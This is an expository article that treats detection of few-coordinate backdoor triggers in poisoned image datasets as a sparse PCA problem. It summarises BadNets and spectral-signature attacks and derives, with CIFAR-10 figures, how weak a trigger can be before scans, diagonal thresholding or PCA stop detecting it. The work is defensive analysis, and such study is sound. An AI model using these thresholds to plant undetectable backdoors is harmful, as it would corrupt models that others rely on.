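# Sparse PCA hardness and the detection of backdoor triggers confined to few coordinates

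## How a trigger on few coordinates shows up in the covariance of the data

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. One common way to plant it is to poison the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the examples and gives them a label of the attacker's choosing, so that ordinary training teaches the model to associate the trigger with that label. The US standards institute NIST defines a *backdoor poisoning attack* in its glossary by this effect on the model's behaviour.

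When a trigger changes only a few pixels, words or features, finding it in a dataset without knowing what to look for closely resembles sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the search for a direction in the data that has unusually high variance and involves only a few of the measured variables. Statisticians know fairly precisely how strong such a direction must be for any test to detect it. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Optimal Detection of Sparse Principal Components in High Dimension*, also gave evidence that fast tests need a stronger one. Between these two levels, the data contain enough information to reveal the direction, but no known fast method can find it. A trigger in that range would be a serious problem for anyone who vets training data. However, the theorems concern idealised Gaussian data, and applying them to poisoned datasets is an inference.

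### Poisoned images

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on photographs of US road signs. They superimposed a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on some of the stop signs and relabelled those signs as speed limits. The trained detector classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean images, so a buyer who tested it on clean images would not have noticed the backdoor. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

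The same researchers tried a much smaller trigger on handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. This trigger is easy to find because that corner is always dark in the clean images, so any bright value there reveals it. A one-pixel trigger is harder to spot in photographs, which have no corner that is always dark. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) put one grey pixel on pictures of planes and labelled them as birds, and one brown pixel on pictures of cars and labelled them as cats. A person would take the grey pixel for cloud and the brown one for dirt. With 250 poisoned images, 5% of the target class, their network gave the attacker's label to nearly 90% of test images with the trigger and was as accurate on clean images as a network trained on clean data.

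### The sparse spike

The covariance matrix of a dataset with d numbers per example is a d × d table. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and each other entry measures how much two coordinates vary together. The matrix determines the variance of the data along any direction, and the direction with the largest variance is the first principal component. A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding between two hypotheses based on the data, here that the data are clean or that they are poisoned. It can err by flagging clean data (a type I error) or by missing poisoned data (a type II error).

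Take n examples that all bear the same class label. Each is a list of d coordinates, which the defender has standardised so that on clean data every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. Assume further that clean examples follow the Gaussian distribution N(0, I), where I is the identity matrix: independent coordinates, each with a bell curve of unit width. This is the null distribution, against which a test compares what it gets. The trigger is a fixed vector δ that adds a or −a to k of the d coordinates and leaves the others alone; those k coordinates are its support. A fraction ε of the examples, the poison fraction, carries it. An example x from the dataset is then

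x = z + bδ,

where z is a clean draw from N(0, I) and b is a coin toss, independent of z, that gives 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise.

The average of x is εδ. Subtracting it leaves

x − εδ = z + (b − ε)δ.

To get the covariance, multiply this vector by its own transpose and take the average. The product of z with itself averages to I. The cross terms between z and δ average to zero, because z has mean zero and is independent of the coin. The last term is δδᵀ times the average of (b − ε)², the variance of the coin, which is ε(1 − ε). So

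Cov(x) = I + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ.

The squared length of δ is ka², since k entries contribute a² each. Writing δ as its length a√k times a unit vector v, whose k nonzero entries are all ±1/√k, gives

Cov(x) = I + θvvᵀ, with θ = ε(1 − ε)ka².

The added term θvvᵀ is a sparse spike of strength θ. The variance is 1 + θ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Verzelen and Arias-Castro (2014), in *Detection and Feature Selection in Sparse Mixture Models*, state the covariance formula for any mixture of two Gaussian groups that share a covariance matrix Σ, with Σ replacing I and the difference between the group means replacing δ.

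The spike changes only the k × k block of the covariance matrix that belongs to the support. Each entry in that block rises or falls by ε(1 − ε)a², which equals θ/k. When the support is wide, the change in any single entry can therefore be small while the change along v, which combines the whole block, is large. A defender who knew the support could combine the right entries directly, so sparse PCA is difficult because the support is unknown.

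The trigger also shifts the mean of the data by εδ. A defender with a trusted clean sample could look for this shift by comparing means. Without one, the defender must centre the suspect data by its own average, which removes the shift. The covariance is then the simplest statistic in which the trigger can still appear.

Berthet and Rigollet put the test in its standard form. The data come from either N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is an unknown unit vector with at most k nonzero entries, and a good test keeps the probability of each type of error below a small chosen level. A defender who knew the true covariance could detect any θ above zero, because the largest eigenvalue of the covariance (the variance along the first principal component) would be 1 + θ instead of 1. But the defender has to estimate the covariance from n examples, and even when the data are clean, the estimated variance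 is above 1 in some directions by chance.

Their poisoned case and the one derived above have the same covariance but different distributions. N(0, I + θvvᵀ) is a single Gaussian cloud stretched along v, while poisoned data form two clouds of the same shape, one with many points and one with few, whose centers are a√k apart. In *Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems*, Jin, Ke and Wang (2015) start from a version of the model with two equally large groups on opposite sides of zero. They replace the two-valued group label with a Gaussian random number, which merges the two clouds into the stretched one. The two distributions differ in their higher moments, so a theorem about the single cloud does not automatically apply to poisoned data.

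### The running example

One set of numbers will serve throughout. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives exactly 5,000 training images for each class. An image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, whole numbers from 0 to 255, as *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) sets out. That makes d = 3,072. Let the defender inspect n = 5,000 images that bear one label, of which 250 carry the trigger. Then ε = 5%, ε(1 − ε) = 0.0475, and

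θ = 0.0475ka².

Inspecting one class at a time makes the trigger easier to detect. The same 250 images make up only 0.5% of all 50,000 training images, so θ would fall to about a tenth of its value if the classes were pooled. The sample would be ten times larger, but sampling error shrinks with the square root of n, so this would offset only about a factor of three of the loss.

What does a = 1 mean for a pixel? It is a shift of one standard deviation. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) lists the standard deviations of the three colour channels over the CIFAR-10 training set as 0.2470, 0.2435 and 0.2616, on a scale where 0 is no light and 1 is full brightness. On the scale from 0 to 255 these come to between 62 and 67 steps, so a = 1 changes a colour value by about a quarter of its whole range. On a pixel of average brightness a shift of about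 2 already reaches pure white. (These figures pool every position and every class. A particular pixel within one class may vary more or less, and the same number of steps would then be a different a.)

Each pixel counts as three coordinates if the trigger changes all its colour values. For three triggers of different extent the formula gives these spike strengths:

| Trigger | k | θ at a = 0.1 | θ at a = 1 | θ at a = 2 |
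|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 3 | 0.0014 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Patch of 2 × 2 pixels | 12 | 0.0057 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 100 pixels | 300 | 0.14 | 14 | 57 |

Halving a divides θ by four, whereas halving the number of poisoned images only about halves it. The value 0.14 appears twice in the table, once for a plainly visible change to one pixel and once for a change of six or seven steps out of 255 to each of a hundred pixels. These two spikes are equally strong, but the first has 3 coordinates in its support and the second has 300, and sparse PCA theory gives very different results for them.

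### Detection, support recovery and row recovery

"Finding the backdoor" can refer to three tasks. Detection is deciding whether the dataset contains any poison. Support recovery is identifying the k coordinates the trigger changes. Row recovery is identifying the poisoned examples, which are rows of the data table. A defender who can only detect poison may have to discard the whole dataset. One who knows the support could mask those pixels, and one who knows the rows could delete them and retrain. Tran and colleagues try to recover the rows, but they use features learned by a network because they found the signal in the raw pixels too weak for their method.

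Detecting the poisoning is easier than sorting the poisoned images from the clean ones, even for a defender who has been told δ. Suppose the trigger is one pixel with a = 1 and the defender projects every image onto v. The clean images have mean 0 and the poisoned ones have mean √3, about 1.7, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The variance of all 5,000 values should be about 1.14 instead of 1. The sampling error of that estimate is about 0.02, so the excess is about seven times the error and detection is practically certain. But the cutoff that makes the fewest mistakes overall misses about 200 of the 250 poisoned images and flags about 24 clean ones. With the 2 × 2 patch at the same a, the group means are about 3.5 apart, and the best cutoff still misses about 47 poisoned images.

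More data would not help sort the rows into groups. Verzelen and Arias-Castro note that, for two equally large groups with known means, the share of misplaced rows cannot fall below the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds half the distance between the means, and this bound does not depend on n. Extra examples improve the estimate of a variance, but each row must still be assigned to a group using only its own d numbers. They therefore expect detection and support recovery to succeed with a much smaller shift than row recovery needs.

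The order of difficulty between finding the support and labelling the rows can also reverse. Jin and colleagues derived separate limits for all three tasks and found settings in which the rows can be labelled but the support cannot be found. This happens when very many coordinates shift by a tiny amount in the same direction. When the coordinates of a row are summed, the shifts accumulate while the noise partly cancels, so the sum separates the groups, but no single coordinate shifts enough to be identified as part of the support. Triggers on a handful of pixels are far from that regime.

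In their formulas, a shift large enough for labelling the rows or finding the support is also large enough for detection, at least with unlimited computing time. But a shift large enough for detection may be too small for the other two tasks, as the 200 missed images show, so a defender who gets a positive test may still be far from having a clean dataset.

### The assumptions

The derivation rests on several idealisations:

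- Clean data are Gaussian. Actual colour values are whole numbers between 0 and 255.
- The coordinates are independent and the defender knows their variances. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. If the clean covariance is some other known matrix Σ, Verzelen and Arias-Castro first multiply the data by Σ^(−1/2), which turns the covariance back into the identity. It also turns δ into Σ^(−1/2)δ, and that vector need not be sparse. If Σ is unknown, they point out, an unusually large eigenvalue is no longer evidence of a second group.
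- The trigger is constant: every poisoned example gets the same δ, and all k changes have the same size. A sticker on a photograph overwrites what was there, so the change it makes depends on the image underneath.
- Apart from the trigger, poisoned examples look like clean ones. In the attacks described above they come from a different class, planes among birds for instance, and the two groups differ in many more coordinates than the trigger touches.

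In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) use a similar model to study how backdoors behave in training. They also assume Gaussian data and add a fixed vector to a fraction of the examples, but they allow any covariance matrix and take the poisoned examples from the opposite class. They trained a simple linear classifier on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 2 × 2 patch in the corner, and then on artificial Gaussian data standing in for the photographs. Clean accuracy and attack success changed with trigger strength in much the same way on both. They poisoned 5% of the whole training set, or about 9% of the images that end up with the target label, which is somewhat more than in the running example.

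## The weakest trigger that unlimited computation could detect

A defender who does not know which k coordinates the trigger changes could, with unlimited computing time, try every set of k coordinates. This exhaustive scan starts to work once the spike strength θ exceeds roughly √(k log(d/k)/n), where log is the natural logarithm. This threshold is called the information-theoretic limit because, up to a constant factor, no test can detect a weaker spike, however long it runs.

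### Scanning every support

Let Σ̂ be the sample covariance matrix, the average of xxᵀ over the n centred examples. For any direction u of unit length, uᵀΣ̂u is the variance of the data along u. Berthet and Rigollet define the k-sparse largest eigenvalue as the greatest variance along any direction with at most k nonzero entries:

λₖ(Σ̂) = max uᵀΣ̂u, over unit vectors u with at most k nonzero entries.

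To compute λₖ, the defender finds the largest eigenvalue of the k × k block of Σ̂ for each set of k coordinates, then takes the maximum over all sets. The test flags the dataset if λₖ exceeds a cutoff.

On poisoned data, λₖ is at least the sample variance along the true direction v, because the scan includes v. The population variance along v is 1 + θ, and the sample variance from n examples falls short of it only by sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n.

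On clean data the true variance is 1 in every direction, but the scan selects the direction whose estimate is highest by chance. For one fixed direction, the probability that the estimate exceeds 1 by more than 2√(t/n) + 2t/n is at most e^(−t), for any t > 0. Each support contains infinitely many directions, so Berthet and Rigollet replace them with a grid of at most 9ᵏ directions, which doubles the bound on the deviation. There are at most (ed/k)ᵏ supports, so the grids contain at most (9ed/k)ᵏ directions in total.

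The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So the chance that any block exceeds 1 by more than 4√(t/n) + 4t/n is at most (9ed/k)ᵏe^(−t). To push this below a chosen error probability η, it is enough to set

t = k log(9ed/k) + log(1/η).

The first term arises because the defender does not know the support. A defender who knew v would need only log(1/η). The probability of a large deviation falls exponentially in t, so searching over many directions raises t only by the logarithm of their number, which is about k log(d/k) when k is small compared with d.

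The theorem that follows has explicit constants. Let

θ̄ = 4√(t/n) + 4t/n + 4√(log(1/η)/n).

If θ̄ ≤ 1, then for every θ above θ̄ the scan has a cutoff at which the chance of flagging clean data and the chance of missing a spike are each at most η. The defender need not know k exactly, because they can run the test for several values of k and divide the permitted error among them.

The square-root form of the limit holds only while k log(d/k)/n is below one. Above one, the term t/n is larger than √(t/n), and the spike strength the scan needs grows like k log(d/k)/n. With 5,000 images and 3,072 coordinates, k log(d/k)/n stays below one for every k.

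This argument uses only the sampling error of the clean data's variances, so the data need not be exactly Gaussian. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, proved a version for any data whose estimated variances converge about as fast as those of Gaussian data. Its constants are larger, and for d = 3,072, k = 16 and 5% errors, its conditions would require about 50,000 images of one class.

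### Why no other test does much better

To show that every test fails below some trigger strength, suppose the attacker picks the spike's k coordinates uniformly at random and sets all k entries of v to 1/√k. A test that worked for every support would also work on average over supports. So if no test works on average, every test fails for some supports.

Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the whole dataset under this random spike divided by its density under clean data. On clean data, L averages 1. If L is almost always close to 1, the two cases produce datasets with nearly the same distribution. The average of L² on clean data (the second moment) measures how much L varies around 1.

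The density under a random spike is an average over supports, so L² is an average over pairs of supports. Berthet and Rigollet calculated what each pair contributes. If two independently drawn supports share R coordinates, then

E₀[L²] = E[(1 − θ²R²/k²)^(−n/2)],

where E₀ is the average over clean datasets and the average on the right runs over random pairs. Two supports with nothing in common contribute exactly 1. Two identical supports contribute a huge number, about 3 × 10¹⁸ for θ = 0.13 and n = 5,000. But with k = 16 and d = 3,072, two random supports coincide only once in about 3 × 10⁴² draws, and on average they share only k²/d = 0.08 coordinates. The second moment therefore stays near 1 until θ is large enough for the contributions of heavily overlapping pairs to outweigh their rarity.

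A simpler bound makes the dependence on θ visible:

E₀[L²] ≤ [1 + (k/d)(e^(nθ²/k) − 1)]ᵏ.

The right-hand side is at most e^C, for a constant C, as long as θ is below √(k log(1 + Cd/k²)/n).

Suppose a test flags clean datasets with probability α. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it flags datasets with the random spike with probability at most √(α E₀[L²]). If the second moment stays bounded while d and n grow, a test whose false alarms become vanishingly rare must also miss almost every spike. Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018), in *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, give a sharper inequality that holds at any sample size. Rearranged, it bounds the share of spiked datasets that a test can catch:

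detection rate ≤ α + √(α(1 − α)(E₀[L²] − 1)).

With a second moment of 2 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, no test can detect more than 27% of spiked datasets. This limit applies to every test, including neural networks and methods nobody has invented yet.

In Berthet and Rigollet's lower bound, for any ν > 0 there is a constant C such that, if θ is below both √(k log(1 + Cd/k²)/n) and 1/√2, every test errs with probability at least ½ − ν, either on clean data or on some k-sparse spike. This bound matches what the scan achieves, up to constants, when d is larger than k² by a factor of some fixed power of k. That condition is reasonable at k = 16, where k² is 256. At k = 55, k² is 3,025, almost equal to d, and the logarithm in the lower bound (with C = 1) is 0.7, while log(d/k) is 4.0.

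*Optimal Estimation and Rank Detection for Sparse Spiked Covariance Matrices* (Cai, Ma and Wu, 2013) closed this gap by also drawing the signs of the k entries at random. When two random directions share several coordinates, the terms in their inner product partly cancel, which keeps the second moment smaller. The paper showed that, for every k up to d, detection is unreliable whenever θ is below both 1 and a small constant times √(k log(ed/k)/n).

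An attacker with a wide trigger benefits from random signs, which brighten some pixels and darken others. If the trigger brightens every coordinate it touches, a defender can sum all d coordinates of each image and measure the variance of the sums. The spike adds θk/d to that variance in standardised units, which exceeds the sampling error once θ is above about d/(k√n). Cai and colleagues found that this makes detection easier once k reaches the order of d^(2/3), or about 210 coordinates here.

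### The limit in the running example

Setting the constants to one gives the nominal limit θ = √(k log(d/k)/n). Since θ = ε(1 − ε)ka², the corresponding shift per coordinate is

a² = √(log(d/k)/(kn)) / (ε(1 − ε)).

For k = 16, about five pixels with all their colour values, θ is near 0.13 and a near 0.41. For k = 55, about 18 pixels, θ is near 0.21 and a near 0.28. These values of a are shifts of about 26 and 18 steps on a colour scale that runs to 255. The wider trigger needs a stronger spike to be detectable, but it spreads that spike over more coordinates, so the detectable change to each one is smaller. With ε fixed, a falls as the fourth root of n, so halving it takes 16 times as many images.

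With its constants included and 5% errors of each kind, the full theorem gives θ̄ = 0.87 at k = 16, nearly seven times the nominal value. The theorem's condition θ̄ ≤ 1 fails from k = 22 upwards, and at k = 55 the formula gives 1.55. But the condition only simplifies the last term of the formula, and the same proof still guarantees that the scan detects the trigger at k = 55 for θ above about 1.6.

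The nominal values of θ are too low to be detectable. For θ = 0.13 and k = 16, the exact second moment is 1.017, so a test that flags 5% of clean datasets can catch at most about 8% of datasets with a random spike. Raising θ to 0.19 at k = 16 increases that limit to only about 10%. At k = 55 and θ = 0.21, the limit is about 11%.

The scan can also do better than its theorem suggests. In the model of the trigger used here all k changes have the same size, so the defender needs to try only directions whose nonzero entries are all ±1/√k. Perry and colleagues analysed scans over such finite lists. For a list of M directions, in the limit of large d and n, detection succeeds if

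2 log(M)/n < θ − log(1 + θ).

For small θ, the right-hand side is about θ²/2, which gives θ > 2√(log(M)/n). In the running example, with 5% errors of each kind, the same tail bound shows that detection succeeds once θ reaches about 0.37 for k = 16 and 0.64 for k = 55. The limit for k = 16 is therefore between θ = 0.19 and θ = 0.37, which corresponds to a between 0.5 and 0.7.

A constant of 2 also appears in an exact result for a related model, in which Gaussian noise is added directly to a d × d matrix containing the spike. Banks, Moore, Vershynin and colleagues (2016), in *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization*, found that when the support is a small fixed share k/d of the coordinates, the limit is 2√((k/d) log(d/k)), in units where ordinary PCA begins to work at 1. In the covariance model, ordinary PCA begins to work at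 θ = √(d/n), so matching the two scales would put the limit at 2√(k log(d/k)/n), which is 0.26 for k = 16 and 0.42 for k = 55. The conversion is heuristic, but both values fall inside the ranges just calculated, and the nominal limit is probably too low by about a factor of two in θ.

These lower bounds concern the single stretched cloud, so a test that uses the two-cloud shape of poisoned data might succeed at a smaller θ. But the scan's guarantee also holds for poisoned data, up to constants, because the clean data are the same and the variance along v is still 1 + θ.

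### The cost of the scan

The number of supports is the binomial coefficient "d choose k". The times below assume a computer that checks a billion supports per second.

| k | Supports among 3,072 coordinates | Time for one scan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 × 10¹² | 1 hour |
| 5 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 26 days |
| 6 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 16 | 2.9 × 10⁴² | 9 × 10²⁵ years |
| 55 | 3 × 10¹¹⁸ | 10¹⁰² years |

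The count assumes that the k coordinates can lie anywhere in the image; a square patch has far fewer possible positions.

For any fixed k, the scan runs in polynomial time, because the number of supports grows like dᵏ. Finding a trigger on exactly four coordinates, or exactly sixteen, is therefore not hard in the formal sense of complexity theory. But at k = 16, doubling d multiplies the work by about 65,000, so a polynomial-time scan can still be impractical. The theory of hardness concerns supports whose size grows with d. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) puts the running time of the exhaustive scan in that setting at roughly exponential in k, apart from slowly growing factors in the exponent.

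A fast algorithm that computes λₖ for arbitrary matrices without visiting every support is very unlikely to exist. A graph can be written as a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and wherever an edge joins two vertices, and 0 elsewhere. Berthet and Rigollet observe that the k-sparse largest eigenvalue of this matrix equals k exactly when the graph contains a clique of size k, which is a set of k vertices all joined to one another. Deciding whether such a clique exists is NP-complete, so a fast method for computing λₖ on every matrix would give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

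But the defender's matrix is the sample covariance of a random dataset, and a test can fail on a few unlucky datasets and still be useful. Berthet and Rigollet point out that some problems that are hard in the worst case are easy on typical inputs, such as splitting a graph into two equal halves with few edges between them. The defender can also replace λₖ with any quantity that is reliably larger on poisoned data than on clean data. NP-completeness therefore does not settle whether a fast test could detect spikes as weak as the scan can.

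## What fast tests detect, and the size of the gap

No known fast test can detect spikes as weak as those the exhaustive scan detects. Up to logarithmic factors, the scan detects spikes of strength θ down to about √(k/n). Fast tests that exploit sparsity need θ near k/√n, and ordinary PCA, which ignores sparsity, needs θ near √(d/n). A defender can run both, so the weakest spike they can detect in practice has θ near the smaller of these two values.

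### Diagonal thresholding

The simplest test uses only the variances on the diagonal of the sample covariance matrix. On clean data every sample variance is 1, up to a random error with standard deviation √(2/n), or 0.02 for 5,000 images. The largest of d such errors is typically about √(2 log d) standard deviations, so the largest clean variance is about 1 + 2√(log d/n). A trigger raises the variance of each coordinate in its support by θ/k. These coordinates stand out once θ/k is comparable to the largest error, that is, once θ is near

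k√(log d/n).

Berthet and Rigollet flag the dataset if the largest variance exceeds a cutoff. Johnstone and Lu, who introduced the method, also used it to find the direction, by keeping the k coordinates with the largest variances and taking the first principal component of the corresponding k × k block. Deshpande and Montanari (2013) report in *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* that, for a fixed θ, this procedure identifies the support when k is below a constant times √(n/log d) and fails when k is above a larger constant times the same quantity.

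For a constant trigger, θ/k equals ε(1 − ε)a², which does not depend on k. The diagonal test therefore needs the same shift a per coordinate whether the trigger covers three coordinates or three hundred. It examines each coordinate separately, so it does not use the fact that the same images deviate in all k. With constants set to one, the required shift in the running example is a = 0.92, or about 59 steps on the colour scale of 255.

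The test also requires the defender to know the clean variances. Standardising each pixel by its standard deviation in the suspect data makes every diagonal entry exactly 1, which removes the signal from the diagonal but preserves most of the signal in the off-diagonal entries. *Do semidefinite relaxations solve sparse PCA up to the information limit?* (Krauthgamer, Nadler and Vilenchik, 2015) notes that for correlation matrices, whose diagonal is always 1, more elaborate methods are provably better than diagonal thresholding.

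A trigger that overwrites pixels, as a sticker does, is harder for this test to detect than one that adds to them. Overwriting removes the natural variation of those pixels in the poisoned images, so the variance of an affected pixel becomes (1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)a². At ε = 5% and a ≈ 1.03, this equals 1, the clean value. Detection would require a ≈ 1.4 instead of 0.92.

### Ordinary PCA

Ordinary PCA computes the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix, with no restriction on the direction. Sampling error makes this eigenvalue large even on clean data. When d and n grow in a fixed ratio, the largest clean eigenvalue tends to

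(1 + √(d/n))²,

which is 3.18 in the running example.

Ding and colleagues state the corresponding result for spiked data, which goes back to Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. If θ is at most √(d/n), the largest eigenvalue tends to the same limit as on clean data, and the leading eigenvector tends to be perpendicular to v. If θ is larger, the eigenvalue tends to

(1 + θ)(1 + d/(nθ)),

which is above the clean limit, and the eigenvector has a positive correlation with v. The two expressions agree at θ = √(d/n), where the transition occurs. For 5,000 images this is θ = 0.78.

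This threshold depends only on the total length of the trigger, not its support size, so a wide trigger can reach θ = 0.78 with a small change to each coordinate. The required shift per coordinate is a ≈ 1.02 at k = 16 and a ≈ 0.55 at k = 55.

Above the transition, PCA can also find the support. Krauthgamer and colleagues proved that, with probability tending to one, the support is given by the positions of the k largest entries of the leading eigenvector. Their theorem applies when the data have more coordinates than examples and k is well below n/log d. Under these conditions, a slower method could do almost no better above the transition.

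### Covariance thresholding

Besides the k variances, the trigger shifts k² − k off-diagonal entries up or down by θ/k. On clean data, an off-diagonal entry differs from zero by only about 1/√n. Krauthgamer and colleagues proposed covariance thresholding, which uses these entries. It sets every entry whose absolute value is below a cutoff to zero, then takes the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix.

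In an example with θ = 1, a support of at most √n/10 coordinates and a cutoff of 5/√n, a noise entry survives only if it is at least five standard deviations from zero. A support entry has a mean of at least 10/√n in absolute value, so it falls below the cutoff only if it deviates from that mean by a similarly rare amount. With 3,072 coordinates, about three of the 4.7 million distinct off-diagonal entries would survive by chance.

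A lower cutoff works better, although it lets in more noise. d'Orsi, Kothari and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse PCA*, sketch why. With a cutoff of about √(log(d/k²)/n), roughly k⁴ noise entries survive, far more than the k² entries that belong to the trigger. But the noise entries are scattered over the whole matrix and mostly cancel, so their largest eigenvalue is only of order k/√n. The trigger's entries form a single block and add up to an eigenvalue of θ. The method succeeds once θ exceeds a constant times

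k√(log(d/k²)/n).

Deshpande and Montanari proved a guarantee of this kind for the following procedure:

1. Split the sample into two halves and compute a covariance matrix from each, minus the identity.
2. In the first matrix, set entries smaller than τ/√n to zero and move all others towards zero by τ/√n, for a suitable constant τ.
3. Take the leading eigenvector of the result.
4. Multiply the second matrix by this eigenvector and keep the coordinates where the product is large.

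The second half has its own independent noise, so errors that affected step 3 do not recur in step 4. For a fixed θ, the procedure finds the support with probability tending to one if n is at least a constant times k² log(d/k²), provided k² is below both n and d/e. By comparison, diagonal thresholding needs k² log d examples.

The improvement is therefore only logarithmic. At k = 16 the two logarithms are 2.5 and 8.0. This would lower the required θ by a factor of 1.8 if the constants were equal, but the proofs do not establish whether they are. As d grows, the improvement exceeds a constant factor only when k is close to √d. D'Orsi and colleagues also showed that it vanishes when n is much smaller than d.

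### The semidefinite relaxation

A different approach is to replace the scan's search with an easier optimisation problem. For a unit vector u, let Z be the matrix uuᵀ. The variance along u is then the sum of the products of corresponding entries of Σ̂ and Z. The scan maximises this sum over matrices Z that have four properties:

- Z is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue.
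- Its diagonal sums to 1.
- It has rank one.
- It has at most k² nonzero entries.

The last two properties make the problem hard. The relaxation drops the rank condition and replaces the limit on the number of nonzero entries with a requirement that the absolute values of the entries of Z sum to at most k. Every matrix the scan considers satisfies this requirement, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The new problem is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time.

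The relaxation maximizes over more matrices than the scan, so its maximum is at least as large, and on poisoned data it is at least about 1 + θ. Berthet and Rigollet bound the maximum on clean data with a thresholding argument. If every entry of Σ̂ changes by at most z, the objective changes by at most kz, because the entries of Z sum to at most k in absolute value. If z is just above the largest off-diagonal noise entry, which is of order √(log d/n), moving every entry towards zero by up to z removes everything off the diagonal, leaving a diagonal matrix whose largest eigenvalue is close to 1. The clean maximum is therefore at most about 1 + kz, and the test succeeds once θ exceeds a constant times k√(log d/n).

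This is the same threshold as the diagonal test's, but the computation takes far longer. The theorem's constants are also large, so for k = 16 and 5% errors the bounds guarantee detection only when θ is at least about 2.4, three times what PCA needs. Berthet and Rigollet therefore propose a statistic that is faster to compute. It is the minimum, over all cutoffs z, of kz plus the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix softened at z as above. This statistic has the same guarantee, requires only eigenvalue computations, and did much better than the diagonal test in their simulations.

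Amini and Wainwright showed that the relaxation would find the support nearly down to the information-theoretic limit whenever its solution had rank one. Krauthgamer and colleagues later proved that the solution does not have rank one when θ is below the PCA transition, d is proportional to n but more than 20 times as large, and k is above 2d/√n but well below d. Their proof does not assume that any problem is computationally hard. In their simulations, the relaxation and diagonal thresholding recovered the spike about equally well.

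The sharper analysis by d'Orsi and colleagues shows that the relaxation matches covariance thresholding up to constants. If d is at most n, it also matches PCA up to constants, so one algorithm covers both regions. Their guarantee applies to poisoned data as well as to the single stretched cloud, because it requires only that each example's signal strength be independent of the noise and that the squared strengths sum to about n. The centred coin tosses b − ε, divided by √(ε(1 − ε)), satisfy both.

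### Where each test is best

The table below leaves out logarithms and constants. The last column gives the θ that the best fast test needs, divided by the θ that the scan needs.

| Support size | Best fast test | θ it needs | Ratio to the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| k below √d | Sparse tests | k/√n | √k |
| k near √d | Sparse tests or PCA | √(d/n) | d^(1/4) |
| k above √d | PCA | √(d/n) | √(d/k) |
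| k near d | PCA | √(d/n) | 1 |

For a fixed sample, the scan's threshold rises with k. The sparse tests' threshold rises faster and reaches PCA's at k = √d. Beyond that point, the best fast threshold stays flat while the scan's keeps rising toward it, so the gap is widest near k = √d. There is no gap when the trigger changes every coordinate, because there is no support to search for.

If a trigger brightens every coordinate it touches and k exceeds √d, the test on summed coordinates described earlier can detect the trigger at a smaller θ than PCA can. The table's last two rows apply to triggers that brighten some coordinates and darken others.

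Every threshold here shrinks like 1/√n, so a factor of √k in θ is equivalent to a factor of k in the number of examples. Because θ grows with a², it is equivalent to a factor of only k^(1/4) in a. For a handful of coordinates, the gap is small by all three measures. Berthet and Rigollet also note that k is small in most examples, so the loss from using a fast test is small too. For k up to about 4, the defender can avoid this loss entirely, because the full scan takes an hour or less.

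### The running example

The tests need the following shifts a in the running example (d = 3,072, n = 5,000 and ε = 5%), if we set constants to one but keep the logarithms.

| k | Scan | Diagonal test | PCA | Best fast θ ÷ scan's θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 1.17 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 4.9 |
| 55 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 3.7 |
| 300 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 2.1 |

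Because of the logarithms, the diagonal test and PCA need the same θ at k = √(d/log d), about 20, rather than at √d = 55. The gap between them and the scan is widest at this crossing point, where it is a factor of 5.5 in θ. Covariance thresholding would move the crossing back towards √d if its constant were also one.

At k = 16, about five pixels, the nominal gap runs from a = 0.41 to 0.92, or from 26 to 59 colour steps. A defender using the diagonal test would need about 24 times as many images, or 120,000 of one class, to detect what the scan detects in 5,000. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images across all ten classes. At k = 55, the gap runs from a = 0.28 to 0.55, or from 18 to 35 colour steps.

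These figures are only nominal, and the constants matter. A cutoff of about 1.085 gives the diagonal test a 5% false alarm rate across all 3,072 clean variances. To catch 95% of triggers with k = 16, the test needs a ≈ 1.2. PCA's transition is exact for very large samples, but just above it the eigenvalue limits for poisoned and clean data are too close to tell apart. At θ = 1 they are 3.23 and 3.18, and the poisoned eigenvalue varies by about 0.025 between datasets. Reliable detection therefore begins near θ = 1, which is a ≈ 1.15 at k = 16 and a ≈ 0.62 at k = 55.

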